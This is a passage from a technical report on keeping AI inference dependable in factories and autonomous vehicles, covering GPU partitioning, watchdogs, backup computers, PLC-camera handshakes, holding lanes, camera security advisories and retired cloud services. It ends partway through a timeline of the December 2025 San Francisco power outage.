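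NVIDIA also warns that ending an MPS program while the GPU is still running its work can make the other programs hang or fail. A watchdog that kills one line's stuck program could therefore also stop the other lines. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) have designed a version of MPS that isolates memory faults, the most common kind. Until a factory has something like it, production lines that must not fail together shouldn't share a GPU through MPS.

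According to NVIDIA, MIG gives each part of the card its own path to memory and its own section of the cache, so a program keeps its speed even if a program in another part uses all the bandwidth it can get. NVIDIA also promises that a failed program in one part won't affect the others. A team should test both claims by deliberately overloading one part and crashing a program in it. Only data-centre cards and some workstation cards support MIG, so an ordinary industrial PC may not have it.

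Dividing the server into fixed parts also makes it slower in normal use. If the server in the queue example divides its 100 requests a second equally among three lines, each line has a capacity of 33.3. When each line sends 20 requests a second, the mean response time is 1/(33.3 − 20), or 75 ms, three times as long as with the shared server, because a line can no longer use the others' spare capacity. But if one line's load rises to 55 requests a second, only that line's queue grows. The other two still average 75 ms, and only about three in a million of their verdicts take longer than 950 ms. A 75 ms average is acceptable with a 950 ms deadline, but it would be far too long for the grape sorter, which had 13.5 ms.

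Each part needs its own server program, because a crash in a shared program would still stop every line. The parts still share a power supply, a driver and usually the main processor, which unpacks the images.

### When to buy a second server

Separate hardware is the most expensive control, so it should usually come last. Quotas and size limits cost almost nothing, and fair scheduling needs only software. If a team buys a second server before setting limits, one tenant may use all the capacity of both.

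A dedicated computer is worth the money where a late result can injure someone. None of the scheduler experiments proved a maximum delay for a real server, so a camera that stops a press when a hand enters needs its own computer beside the machine. Several lines can share a server if a late verdict only sends a good part to the reject bin. Even then, the operator might split the lines between two smaller servers, so that a request that crashes one server would stop only half the lines. Each server would have half the capacity and half the demand, which would double the mean response time from 25 to 50 ms according to the M/M/1 formula.

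## Detecting a failure and bringing the vehicle to a safe state

Even a computer that serves a single car can crash or fall behind. The car must then detect the failure, confirm it, hand control to a part that still works and stop in an acceptable place. Reacting too readily is also dangerous, because braking for a nonexistent fault can cause a collision behind the car.

### Detecting silence, late results and frozen results

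A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Each heartbeat resets a watchdog, an independent timer. If the heartbeats stop, the timer runs out and the watchdog restarts the program or triggers a switch to a backup. At least one watchdog should be outside the main computer, with its own clock and power supply, because a timer inside a computer stops when the computer does.

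CentOS Automotive SIG, a project that adapts Linux for vehicles, sets the kernel, the core of the operating system, to halt even after errors that aren't fatal, because its developers prioritize detecting a problem over recovering from it. An outside watchdog can detect a halted computer much more easily than one that keeps running with corrupted data.

A heartbeat can continue after the detector has stopped working, because many programs send it from a separate thread, which runs alongside the main work and keeps going if the detector gets stuck in an endless loop. The detector should send its heartbeat only when it has finished a frame, and include the frame's number. If the number stops rising, the program is still running but is stuck.

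A frozen camera is harder to notice, because the detector may keep processing the same picture under new frame numbers. Image sensors produce random noise, so two successive pictures are almost never identical in every pixel, and an exact repeat probably means the camera has frozen. The program can also occasionally process a stored test picture to check that it finds the expected objects, although each test takes as long as processing one frame.

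Results can also arrive regularly but too late. To detect this, each frame should carry the time the camera took it, and the planner should check a result's age before using it. The camera's and computer's clocks must be synchronized. If the camera's clock is 80 ms ahead, a result that is 200 ms old appears only 120 ms old.

Autoware's *pipeline_latency_monitor* describes a tool that adds up the processing times of successive steps and warns if the total exceeds a limit. The default limit is 1,000 ms, which is longer than the 750 ms the car in the earlier example had to start braking. Because the tool adds up processing times, it can miss time that data spends waiting between steps, unless the team includes a fixed allowance for it.

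Autoware's *topic_state_monitor* checks whether messages arrive often enough. By default, it reports an error after one second without a message, and a warning if the rate falls below one message every two seconds. A detector that slowed from 30 results a second to two would trigger neither, although a car at 20 m/s would travel 10 m between results. A team therefore has to replace the defaults with limits based on its own time budget.

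### How long to wait before acting

A single late heartbeat may mean only that the computer was briefly busy. Suppose the program sends 30 heartbeats a second, or 108,000 an hour, and one in 1,000 is late for harmless reasons. If late heartbeats are independent, a watchdog that acts after *n* late heartbeats in a row raises about 108,000 × 0.001ⁿ false alarms an hour.

| Misses before the alarm | Detection time | Distance at 20 m/s | False alarms |
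|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 ms | 0.7 m | 108 an hour |
| 2 | 67 ms | 1.3 m | One in 9 hours |
| 3 | 100 ms | 2.0 m | One in 9,300 hours |

Late heartbeats tend to come in groups, because a hot chip or a crowded junction slows several frames in a row, so waiting for a third miss prevents fewer false alarms than it would if misses were independent. If each late heartbeat has an even chance of being followed by another, a watchdog that waits for three misses raises more than a dozen false alarms an hour. A team therefore has to measure how misses cluster on a fully loaded computer before it chooses the limit.

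The car can also react in two steps. After the second miss it could stop accelerating, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and after the third it could switch to the backup.

Some faults come and go. *What's missing from ROS 2 diagnostics (and what we built)* describes a sensor that switches between "error" and "OK" 50 times in a minute, producing 50 separate, unfiltered reports. A car that reacted to each report would repeatedly apply and release its brakes. One remedy is a counter that rises quickly with every bad report, falls slowly with every good one and triggers the reaction when it reaches a set level.

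The car also needs a rule for returning to normal driving. Autoware's *mrm_handler*, the program that chooses the emergency manoeuvre, prevents the car from returning to normal by itself once an emergency has lasted more than five seconds.

### From the last heartbeat to standstill

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a heartbeat every 33 ms. The watchdog acts after three missed heartbeats, switching to the backup takes 200 ms, and the backup brakes gently at 3 m/s².

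| Event | Time since the last heartbeat | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Third missed heartbeat | 100 ms | 2 m |
| Backup takes control | 300 ms | 6 m |
| Car stands still | 7.0 s | 73 m |

Braking takes 20²/(2 × 3), or about 67 m, so most of the distance depends on how hard the car brakes. Halving the detection time would save 1 m, while braking at 6 m/s² would save 33 m. The calculation leaves out the build-up of brake pressure, which could add as much as 4 m if it took 200 ms.

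A gentle stop is suitable only if the road ahead is clear. In the earlier example, a pedestrian came into view 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. If the backup again took over after 300 ms and braked at 3 m/s², the car would need 42 m to stop and would hit the pedestrian. At 6 m/s² it would need about 23 m, or 26 m allowing for the time brake pressure takes to build up. The backup therefore needs to detect obstacles so that it can choose how hard to brake.

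### Restarting, a smaller backup or a full duplicate

Restarting the failed program is the simplest response, and it suits a passenger display or a logger. It is usually too slow for a detector, as explained in the section on deadlines. Restarting is more useful once a backup has control, but someone then has to decide whether the recovered program may drive again.

| | Restart | Reduced-function backup | Full duplicate |
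|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Usually seconds | Fractions of a second, if already running | Fractions of a second, if already running |
| Afterwards, the car can | Continue, if the restart works | Stop or pull over | Drive on to a better place, or continue |
| Extra cost | Very little | A smaller computer and separate software | Roughly double the computing hardware, power and cooling |
| Main weakness | The same input may crash it again | It can't complete the trip | Identical software can fail at the same moment |

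Either type of backup should already be tracking traffic when the fault occurs, because a newly started tracker may need several frames to confirm the objects around the car.

Redundant driving computers also need a way to select which one controls the vehicle. If the link between them breaks, each may treat the other as failed, and both may send steering commands. Kambe, Kurihara and colleagues propose a leader-election algorithm for this, a set of rules for selecting one computer as the leader.

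The number of computers a car needs depends on how they fail. Elektrobit's *The safe state* explains that a system comparing two computers can detect that their outputs differ but not which one is wrong, so it can only shut down safely. With three, it can use the output that two of them agree on and continue. If a computer stops producing output, however, it is clear which one failed, so two are enough for most of the failures in this report.

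### Why an identical backup fails on the same input

A duplicate computer protects against a broken chip or a loose cable, but not against a fault in the software that both computers run. Two copies of the same program that receive the same data will fail on the same bad value, as both navigation units on Ariane 5 did. A duplicate also does not help against overload, because a crowd that produces too many bounding boxes for one tracker to process will overload the other as well.

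*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) includes such shared failures in a mathematical comparison of four designs for a driverless motorway function. It assumes that each complex part, such as a complete driving channel, fails once in 100,000 hours, and that one failure in eight affects several parts at once. For a main and a backup channel, these figures give a one in 10 billion chance that both fail independently in the same hour. The chance of a shared failure in that hour is about one in 800,000, so shared failures almost entirely determine how much the backup helps.

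A backup built by another team with different sensors and libraries shares fewer faults with the main system, but it costs far more to develop and test. It can also cause stops when nothing has failed, because healthy channels may disagree. For example, one may plan to pass a parked van while another plans to wait behind it. In one of the four designs, three differently written channels vote, and the car performs a stored emergency stop if no two produce similar enough outputs. This design kept the car operating the longest of the four when fault-free channels disagreed at most once in 100,000 hours, but the shortest when they disagreed once in 10,000 hours.

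The other three designs pair a main driving system with a fallback and some way of checking them. One ends the trip if the main system, the fallback or the monitor fails. Another keeps driving if only the fallback has failed, which lets it operate longer. This design was the safest over the 35,000 hours studied, but in the very long run it was more likely to end in an unsafe state than the more cautious design, because further failures could occur while it drove without a fallback.

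Drago and colleagues did not model repairs. An operator who takes a car out of service as soon as its fallback fails would avoid much of that long-run risk. The model also omits the time needed to detect a fault, and its failure rates are preliminary estimates made with an industry working group. The model is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real car will fail.

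Giving the backup fewer functions can be a cheaper way to make it differ from the main system. If it uses radar to check only whether something is in the car's path, it needs neither the main detector nor its tracker, and a crowd adds little to its computation. It will drive worse than the main system, but it only has to drive for a few seconds.

### What Autoware, Apollo and Waymo document

Autoware's *Fail-safe* describes three minimal risk manoeuvres, the movements that take a car to its minimal risk condition. A comfortable stop brakes gently, an emergency stop brakes as hard as possible, and a pull-over moves the car to the side of the road before stopping. A car can switch from a comfortable stop or a pull-over to an emergency stop, but not back. The standard launch configuration disables the pull-over.

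The handler's default settings also switch off the comfortable stop, which leaves only the emergency stop. According to Autoware, the handler orders an emergency stop if it goes 0.5 seconds without receiving a report of which driving modes are available. It checks ten times a second, so at 20 m/s the car may travel 12 m before the handler orders the stop. If the handler runs on the same computer as the rest of the software, a failure of that computer stops both, and another device has to apply the brakes.

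Baidu's Apollo uses one program, Monitor, to detect failures in the modules and hardware, and another, Guardian, to react to them. Guardian sits between the driving software and the vehicle. According to the version 3.0 documentation, it blocks the normal commands after a failure and slows the car gently if the ultrasonic sensors work and detect no obstacle. It brakes hard if the sensors don't respond or if a driver ignores a collision warning for ten seconds. The second condition assumes that someone is in the driver's seat.

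According to the Chinese-language guide *Guardian 安全守护模块*, the code differs from that description. A temporary section of the code makes Guardian ignore the ultrasonic sensors, so Guardian brakes hard only if Monitor requests it. Guardian runs every 10 ms, but if Monitor stops sending messages, Guardian waits 2.5 seconds before acting. At 20 m/s, the car travels 50 m in that time.

Guardian then applies the brakes at 25% or 50% and straightens the steering. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that goes straight for the 67 m of the gentle stop ends up about 4.4 m to the side of its original path, more than the width of a typical lane. Baidu's commercial robotaxis may work differently. Apollo advertises them as having comprehensive redundancy and a strategy for reaching a minimal risk condition without a driver.

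Waymo has described both a reduced backup and one closer to a duplicate. Waymo (2016) describes a second computer whose only job was to monitor the main one and, if necessary, pull the car over or stop it. It could take the car's surroundings into account, for example to avoid stopping in the middle of a junction. Waymo's current technology page still lists a secondary computer that runs all the time and can bring the car to a safe stop. Separate collision-avoidance systems can slow or stop the car if the main system doesn't respond, and the steering and brakes also have backups.

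Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes the computer as "two independent engines" that normally work as one unit, with each able to take over if the other has a fault. The two descriptions may refer to different generations of cars, and neither gives a switching time. If the two halves normally share the work, a fault in one leaves less computing power for the same road, and the car may have to slow down or use simpler models. Waymo doesn't explain how much the software differs between the two halves, although that largely determines whether one bad input could stop both.

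### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

The best manoeuvre depends on the road and the fault. In examples from BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a proposed hierarchy of stopping places that runs from stopping on the spot, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the entrance of a hospital emergency department. The better places usually take longer to reach and require more of the car to keep working on the way.

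| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Driving time from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes, their power supply and a trigger | About 7 s |
| Stop in the lane | Also steering, and either lane detection or a stored path | About 7 s |
| Pull over | Also position, a map or view of the roadside, detection ahead, beside and behind, and a planner | From about 10 s to a minute or more |

The stored path is a simple way to keep a car in its lane. With every normal command, the main computer sends the steering and brake controllers a path that ends in a stop. If the commands stop arriving, the controllers follow the last path they received. In this example the path has to cover at least 67 m, and it can't be adjusted for a cyclist who enters the lane after the computer has failed. In their main comparison, Drago and colleagues assumed that such a stored manoeuvre succeeds 85% of the time,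 which is again an estimate.

Pulling over requires much more. Suppose the car slows to 10 m/s and takes five seconds to cross a lane where traffic travels at 30 m/s. A vehicle in that lane gains 100 m on the car during the lane change, so the backup must detect vehicles more than 100 m behind or rely on the other driver to brake. If the nearest safe place is 500 m away, the car needs another 50 seconds to reach it.

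A backup computer that fails at random once in 100,000 hours on average has about a one in six million chance of failing during a minute of driving. Faults that affect both computers are a greater danger, such as a failing power supply, a hot computer compartment or a problem with a camera they share. If the main computer has crashed but the backup has its own power and sensors, the car can reasonably look for a shoulder to stop on. If the supply voltage is falling, the car should stop before it loses power.

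The choice of manoeuvre can change while the car is carrying it out. A car that loses its rear sensors while pulling over should stop in its lane, and if it then loses its steering, it can still brake. The team has to test each of these changes as well as the complete manoeuvres. Waymo also varies its response with the type of road and the traffic.

### Shutdowns that end in abrupt braking

BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises an investigation by the news site TechCrunch into hard braking and sudden manoeuvres during tests. In some cases, a vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, stopped suddenly in a "nogo" event, a total shutdown of the automated systems in response to an internal problem. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that one Zoox employee said these shutdowns caused extremely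 abrupt braking, even at high speed.

This testimony can't show how often shutdowns happen, because neither article gives the number of shutdowns or the distance driven. SlashGear reports at least 24 injuries for 2024 and 2025, but that count includes Waymo's test drivers and injuries from swerving and braking for objects that weren't there. The Zoox drivers were in modified Toyota Highlanders, so their accounts don't establish how the company's purpose-built robotaxis behave with passengers. According to BGR, Zoox replied that it takes worker injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles driven.

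Zoox's 2025 recall involved software that kept running but made a poor decision, whereas in a "nogo" event the software shuts down. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that US regulators had opened an investigation after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions, which injured motorcyclists. Zoox attributed at least some of the unnecessary braking to software that reacted too cautiously to cyclists near a crossing.

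Sudden braking poses the same danger to the driver behind, whatever caused it. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m apart, and the following driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The following driver needs 63 m to stop. If the vehicle in front brakes at 3 m/s², the driver has 97 m, but if it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver has only 55 m and the vehicles collide. Full braking is therefore a poor default for a shutdown on an open road, and a small backup that can only sense the road ahead and brake gently would prevent this collision.

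## Running an inspection line when the model stops

When an AI model fails, a factory has more options than a car. It can let unchecked parts through, set them aside or stop the line. But the line's controller must first identify the unchecked parts, using signals it exchanges with the camera for every part. *Engineering Framework for Intelligent Vision Inspection Systems (EF-IVIS)* therefore treats communication and synchronisation as part of the inspection itself.

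### The signals between controller and camera

OPC Foundation's *Introduction to Machine Vision systems*, part of a communication standard for industrial machines, describes the usual arrangement. The line's controller, the PLC, announces a part, waits for the verdict and then acts on it. Cognex's *PROFINET IO Module Reference Table*, a camera maker's manual, gives the steps in more detail:

1. The camera signals that it is ready for a trigger.
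2. The PLC sets the trigger when a part arrives and holds it until the camera acknowledges it.
3. The camera takes a picture and gives it a number, which the PLC stores with the part's own number.
4. The camera sends the verdict and signals that the result is valid.
5. The PLC reads the verdict and acknowledges it.

The PLC also needs its own timer, because a crashed camera can't send a fault signal. The timer starts with the trigger. If it runs out before a valid verdict arrives, the PLC records the part as uninspected.

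Several of these signals are easy to misread. A Cognex camera that is offline still acknowledges the trigger, but also sets a separate signal for a missed image. A PLC that checks only the acknowledgement will wait for a result from an image that was never taken. In MVTec's *Communication between Plug-in and PLC*, which covers another vision product, a start command counts as successful as soon as the job has started. In OPC Foundation's *VisionAutomaticModeStateMachineType*, "Ready" means only that the system can accept another job, and the previous result may still be pending.

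The pass signal is the most dangerous one to misread because it shows the result of the last completed job. If the camera hangs just after a good part, the signal may stay at "pass", and a PLC that only reads that signal at the gate would let every later part through. Eiynck, King and Maves describe a handshake that prevents this. The vision system sets an "Inspection Done" signal only after it has set all the pass and fail outputs, and clears it once the PLC has read them. The PLC must then see a new "Done" signal before it accepts another result.

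Verdicts can also get lost when the PLC is slow to read them. The Cognex camera can store up to eight results, which is 0.8 seconds of production at ten parts a second. When the store is full, the camera discards new results until there is room. With storage switched off, each new result overwrites the last one, so the older verdict is lost. In both cases the PLC gets no verdict for a part even though the model worked correctly, and it can detect this from a gap in the picture numbers.

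### A late verdict on the wrong part

Suppose a part arrives every 100 ms and the PLC waits 70 ms for each verdict. The model normally returns one in 40 ms but takes 120 ms for part 41.

| Time | Event | What a PLC that ignores picture numbers does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Part 41 triggers the camera | Waits for a verdict |
| 70 ms | The timer runs out | Records part 41 as uninspected |
| 100 ms | Part 42 triggers the camera | Waits for a verdict |
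| 120 ms | The verdict on part 41 arrives | Applies it to part 42 |
| 160 ms | The verdict on part 42 arrives | Leaves it in the camera's store |
| 200 ms | Part 43 triggers the camera | Applies the verdict on part 42 to part 43 |

Every later verdict now applies to the part behind the one in the picture, which is the off-by-one error mentioned in the section on deadlines. The number of rejects stays normal, so the error doesn't show up in the daily statistics and can continue until someone resets the line.

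To prevent this, the PLC should accept a verdict only if its number matches that of the picture being judged. Cognex supplies PLC code that handles the exchange, stores the picture number so that the PLC can read the matching result, and sets an error flag if the camera missed a picture. The number has 16 bits, so at ten parts a second it returns to zero after about 109 minutes. The PLC must therefore test whether the two numbers are equal, because a rule such as "discard any number lower than the last" would fail at each return to zero.

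Under the OPC Foundation standard, each result must include the vision system's own job number, but the part number is optional. The PLC therefore needs a list that links the two. The standard also allows a verdict to arrive very late, because after an error the vision system tries to resume and finish the job it was working on. On a line that moves ten parts per second, if recovery takes 20 seconds, the part is 200 places further on when its verdict arrives.

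Matching numbers doesn't help if the parts change places. If a worker lifts a part off the belt between the camera and the gate, every part behind it reaches the gate one place early. A sensor just before the gate can detect the gap.

### Passing, rejecting, diverting or stopping

When a verdict is missing, the PLC can pass the part, reject it, divert it for checking or stop the belt. The table shows the consequences of each choice during a 20-second outage, at ten parts a second and with 1% of parts defective.

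| Reaction | Cost of the outage | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | About 2 defective parts continue | Cosmetic defects, or parts that a later station checks |
| Reject | About 198 good parts go to waste | Cheap parts, and food or medicines that nobody can recheck |
| Divert | 200 parts need checking | Safety-critical or expensive parts |
| Stop | The line makes 200 fewer parts | Parts that must not continue unchecked when there is nowhere to hold them |

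If the model stops on a line that checks shampoo bottles for scratches, letting the bottles through is usually sensible. The factory should still record the part numbers so that it can find the batch if customers complain.

A cracked brake disc could injure someone, so an unchecked disc must not leave the factory. Scrapping 198 good discs would be expensive, so it is better to divert them to a holding area. The gate should also lead there when it has no power, because a failed PLC can't move it.

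A factory can't release an unchecked medicine. Ferrari and colleagues reject a whole strip of five vials if the model flags any one of its regions. Their rule accepts more false rejects to let fewer defects through, and the same reasoning supports rejecting a strip with no result. If the factory can quarantine the strips and inspect them later, it can avoid wasting good ones. Holding food may not be possible because it spoils or cools.

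When an inspection job stops, the belt may still carry parts that the camera has photographed. The OPC Foundation distinguishes "Stop", which keeps as many results as possible, from "Abort", which ends the job as fast as possible without regard to the data. For an orderly halt, the PLC should use "Stop" so that these parts still get inspection results.

### Processes that can't stop at once

A steel mill can't stop in the middle of a hot bar without making scrap, so its operators have to decide whether to keep rolling without the model. *Process Integrated Computer Vision for Real-Time Failure Prediction in Steel Rolling Mill* (2025) gives enough figures to estimate how much production that would lose. About 60 times a month, hot steel left its path and piled up (a cobble), stopping production for about 30 minutes each time. Camera warnings helped prevent nearly ten cobbles a month.

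Ten a month is about one every 72 hours. If the cameras fail for an hour, the chance of a cobble that they would have prevented is therefore about 1 in 72, and the expected loss is 25 seconds of production. Stopping the mill for that hour would cost 60 minutes. The mill should keep rolling and tell its operators that they have no automatic warning. (The saving is probably a little smaller than reported. Ten cobbles are five hours, which at the stated 2.1 million rupees an hour comes to 10.5 million, compared with the 11.5 million given.)

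This calculation works because the cameras only add a warning. If they were the only check for cracks in the finished steel, the mill would have to mark the uninspected length. At 10 m/s, a 20-second outage leaves 200 m to inspect later or cut out.

In continuous inspection, a timeout for each part doesn't work because there are no separate parts. The OPC Foundation calls a timeout meaningless for continuous jobs, since they normally don't end by themselves. The controller should instead check the age of the latest result, as a watchdog does in a car.

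### A holding lane for a 20-second restart

Suppose a line makes one brake part every 100 ms, the timeout is 70 ms, and restarting the model takes 20 seconds. On the similar line in the section on deadlines, a verdict could take up to 950 ms because the gate was 50 cm beyond the camera. The 70 ms timeout settles each part before the next one arrives, which makes matching verdicts to parts much simpler, but it also discards verdicts that would have reached the gate in time.

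As before, the restart affects 200 parts. On a belt moving at 0.5 m/s, they are 5 cm apart. If they keep that spacing in the holding lane, it must be

200 × 0.05 m = 10 m long

A folded lane or a stack of trays would take up less floor space. Pushing the parts together would also help, if they can touch without scratching.

Suppose the inspection station can check 12 parts a second and the line normally sends it 10. The spare capacity is two parts a second, so rechecking takes

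200 / (12 − 10) = 100 s

The belt has to run at 0.6 m/s during this time to fit the extra parts in. The time needed depends heavily on the spare capacity. A station that could check only 10.5 parts a second would need 400 seconds to check the extra parts, and one person who takes five seconds per part would need nearly 17 minutes.

Parts that the model wrongly rejects may need the same capacity. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) tested a system that inspects fuel injector needles at Bosch. In a set of 380 needles, the system found all 104 defective ones but rejected 10.9% of the good ones. Adding rules based on the factory's own quality standards had reduced that rate from 57.6%. At 10.9%, the line in this example would send about one good part a second for rechecking. That would leave only about half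 the spare capacity, so clearing the lane would take about 220 seconds.

A second failure could occur before the lane is empty, but a 20 m lane has room for two full restarts. The PLC must stop the belt while the lane still has ten free places, because about ten uninspected parts will still be between the camera and the gate.

The PLC also needs a rule for when to accept the model's results again. Cognex's *Industrial Communications Signals* describes a "System Ready" signal, which means that the device has fully started and can process triggers. The signal doesn't show that the right model is loaded or that the lights work. Sending one good and one defective test part past the camera checks both in a few seconds, although each extra second adds ten parts to the lane. The PLC should also reject results marked as simulated. The OPC Foundation standard requires that mark whenever a vision system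 is in simulation mode, which a technician could forget to switch off after a repair.

### What documented systems report

Published studies report processing times but contain almost no information about outages. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a working cell that inspects cooker hoods at a Turkish factory. *Research on a Unified Multi-Type Defect Detection Method for Lithium Batteries* reports a test on a simulated production line.

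| Product | Where the model ran | Reported time | Published outage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooker hoods | Server beside the cell | 250 ms per image, about 500 ms until the result is on screen | None |
| Medicine vials | Computer on the machine | 0.17 ms per image section, 60 sections per strip | None |
| Steel | Central server | 280 ms per image | Stoppages of the mill, not of the cameras |
| Batteries | Simulated line | Alarm within 50 ms | No fault shutdown in 72 hours |

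The reported processing times are ambiguous. For the vials, 60 sections at 0.17 ms each take about 10 ms, well within the 500 ms available. But Ferrari and colleagues also report an average of 0.4873 per strip, with no unit. If the unit is seconds, the average strip finishes only about 13 ms before the limit, and some strips are probably late.

Only the battery test has a figure for uninterrupted running, 72 hours, which isn't long. A system that fails once a day on average would have a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. The tested system processed more than 100,000 samples, about one every 2.6 seconds, which is much slower than the brake line.

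At first, an operator of the cooker-hood cell had to start each program by hand in the right order, which was slow and led to mistakes. Ünal and colleagues wrote a launch file that starts the programs in sequence, and added a single start and stop button. They say the cell now recovers from power cuts with little help, but they don't say how long this takes or how often it happens.

No public study appears to report how often a production inspection system stops, how long it stays down or how many parts pass unchecked. Commercial secrecy is part of the reason. Krishnaraj and Chopade, for example, report that their system cut the time per needle by 27.3% compared with manual inspection, but Bosch doesn't allow them to publish the actual time. A factory therefore has to ask suppliers for their logs and keep its own from the first day.

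### Security advisories for industrial cameras

Advisories from manufacturers and governments describe what an attacker could do to an industrial camera, but not how often attacks happen. A July 2023 Siemens advisory covers the MV500 series, which reads codes printed or engraved on parts. Specially made network packets could stop these readers until someone restarted them by hand. *Siemens SIMATIC MV500 Devices*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the flaws as easy to exploit remotely.

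If a technician has to restart the device manually and needs ten minutes to reach it, 6,000 parts go by, enough to fill 300 m of holding lane. The lane can hold the parts that arrive during a quick automatic restart, but the PLC has to stop the belt for any longer outage.

Some devices never get a fix. SICK (2026) reported a flaw in its InspectorP6xx cameras that lets anyone on the network read and change internal files without a login. Two of the five series have a firmware update. For the other three, SICK advises customers to let only trusted people and devices reach the camera. The flaw scores 9.4 out of 10, mainly because of the danger to data and settings, and its direct effect on availability is rated low.

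An advisory can also mention denial of service when the inspection itself may be unaffected. CISA's *Cognex In-Sight Explorer and In-Sight Camera Firmware* (2025) lists several flaws in older Cognex cameras. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-54860 Detail*, the denial-of-service flaw lets failed logins block the service that technicians use for updates and remote restarts. The entry does not show that the camera stops inspecting. But if the camera hangs for another reason while the service is blocked, someone has to restart it in person.

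Another flaw in the same advisory lets a user with limited rights change the camera's network settings, which could cut it off from the PLC. Nozomi Networks, which found the flaws, says Cognex plans no patches, although the camera it tested was still on sale. Cognex recommends switching to newer models. Nozomi sells a product that detects such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaws.

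The most useful protection for all these cameras is a separate network that only the PLC and a few maintenance computers can reach. This also keeps out accidental floods of traffic from office equipment. The separate network doesn't help if a maintenance computer is infected, so the timeout in the PLC is still necessary.

### Where to run the model

A model can run on a computer at the line, on a server for the whole plant or on a supplier's computers over the internet. The time needed to send an image may alone rule out one of these options. An uncompressed Full HD colour image, for example, is 6.2 MB.

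| | Computer at the line | Plant server | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to send one image | 10 ms at 5 Gbit/s | 50 ms at 1 Gbit/s | 500 ms at 100 Mbit/s |
| A failure can stop | One line | Every line it serves | Every line, and other customers too |
| Who repairs it | Plant staff, with a spare | Plant staff | The supplier |
| Main long-term risk | Updates end | Updates end | The service ends |

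With a 70 ms timeout, the plant server would have only 20 ms left for everything else, and the hosted service would always be too late. Compressing the image or sending only the part's outline reduces the delay but also takes some time. Even in the cooker-hood cell, where the server is beside the robot, Ünal and colleagues attribute about half of the 500 ms to network transfer. A 500 ms delay is acceptable there because each product takes 61 seconds to check.

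When a plant server is busy, the lines also have to wait for one another. But the factory has only one machine to maintain and update. The steel mill uses a central server successfully, partly because a missed warning there rarely does much harm.

For a line that makes ten parts a second, a computer at the line is usually the best choice. The computer on Ferrari and colleagues' vial machine keeps its operating system on a small memory card that programs can't write to, and stores data on a separate drive. Logs therefore can't fill the card, and a power cut is less likely to damage it. A technician with a prepared spare could probably replace the card in minutes.

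Slower checks, such as a second opinion on parts already in the holding lane, can use a hosted service. The line can then keep running during an internet outage, as long as the lane has room.

### When a supplier retires the service

A provider can also shut down a hosted service deliberately. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offered Lookout for Vision, which let factories build their own inspection models. AWS's *Exploring alternatives and seamlessly migrating data from Amazon Lookout for Vision* announced that the service would close to new customers on 10 October 2024 and to everyone on 31 October 2025. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* now lists the service under the later date.

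AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Lookout for Vision* carries a notice that customers can no longer open the service's console or resources after its closing date. The same page explains that AWS runs its computers at separate sites so that applications can switch between them without interruption. This protects against a fire or power failure at one site, but not against AWS retiring the service, which closes it at every site at once. An availability figure doesn't cover retirement either, because a service can run without failure until the day it closes.

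CRN's *AWS Ending Support For These 10 Services* reports that AWS also set 31 May 2026 as the end of Panorama, which brought computer vision to cameras on customers' own sites. AWS's *Preserve access and explore alternatives for Amazon Lookout for Equipment* gives 7 October 2026 as the end of Lookout for Equipment, which predicted machine failures. A factory that had built its monitoring on these two services and Lookout for Vision would have had to replace all three within a year.

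Existing customers of Lookout for Vision had almost 13 months to move their models after the service closed to new customers. That is enough time to move one model, but a company with dozens of lines, or one that must prove to a medicines regulator that the new model works, might need longer. The images are often the hardest part to replace. Ferrari and colleagues trained their vial model on 2.8 million image sections from 782 strips, each photographed repeatedly. A factory that stores its images and labels only with the supplier may have to collect them again.

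Before signing a contract, a factory should therefore estimate how long it would take to train, test and approve a replacement model, and ask for a notice period at least that long. It should also keep its own copies of the images and labels, and a set of test parts. If the contract allows exporting the trained model, the factory can try running it on a local computer while the hosted service still works.

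## Preventing one fault from stopping a whole fleet

When Amazon retired its inspection service, every factory still using it lost access on the same day. A robotaxi fleet also depends on shared parts, and these can fail without warning. The cars usually run the same software version, exchange data with the same cloud service over the same mobile network, and ask the same group of people for help. A fault in a shared part, which engineers call a common cause, can stop hundreds of cars at once, even if each has its own backup computer.

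The availability of a single car doesn't show whether a whole fleet can stop at once. Suppose each of 800 cars stops once every 1,000 hours and blocks the road for 20 minutes. Each car is available 99.97% of the time, and on average fewer than one is blocking a road at any moment. If instead the cars never fail individually, but the cloud service they need fails for three hours once a year, each car is still available 99.97% of the time, but all 800 stop together.

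### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

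Waymo (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), both filed with California's transport regulator, describe what happened this time. SFMTA wrote its comments with the city's emergency, fire and police departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals fail, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
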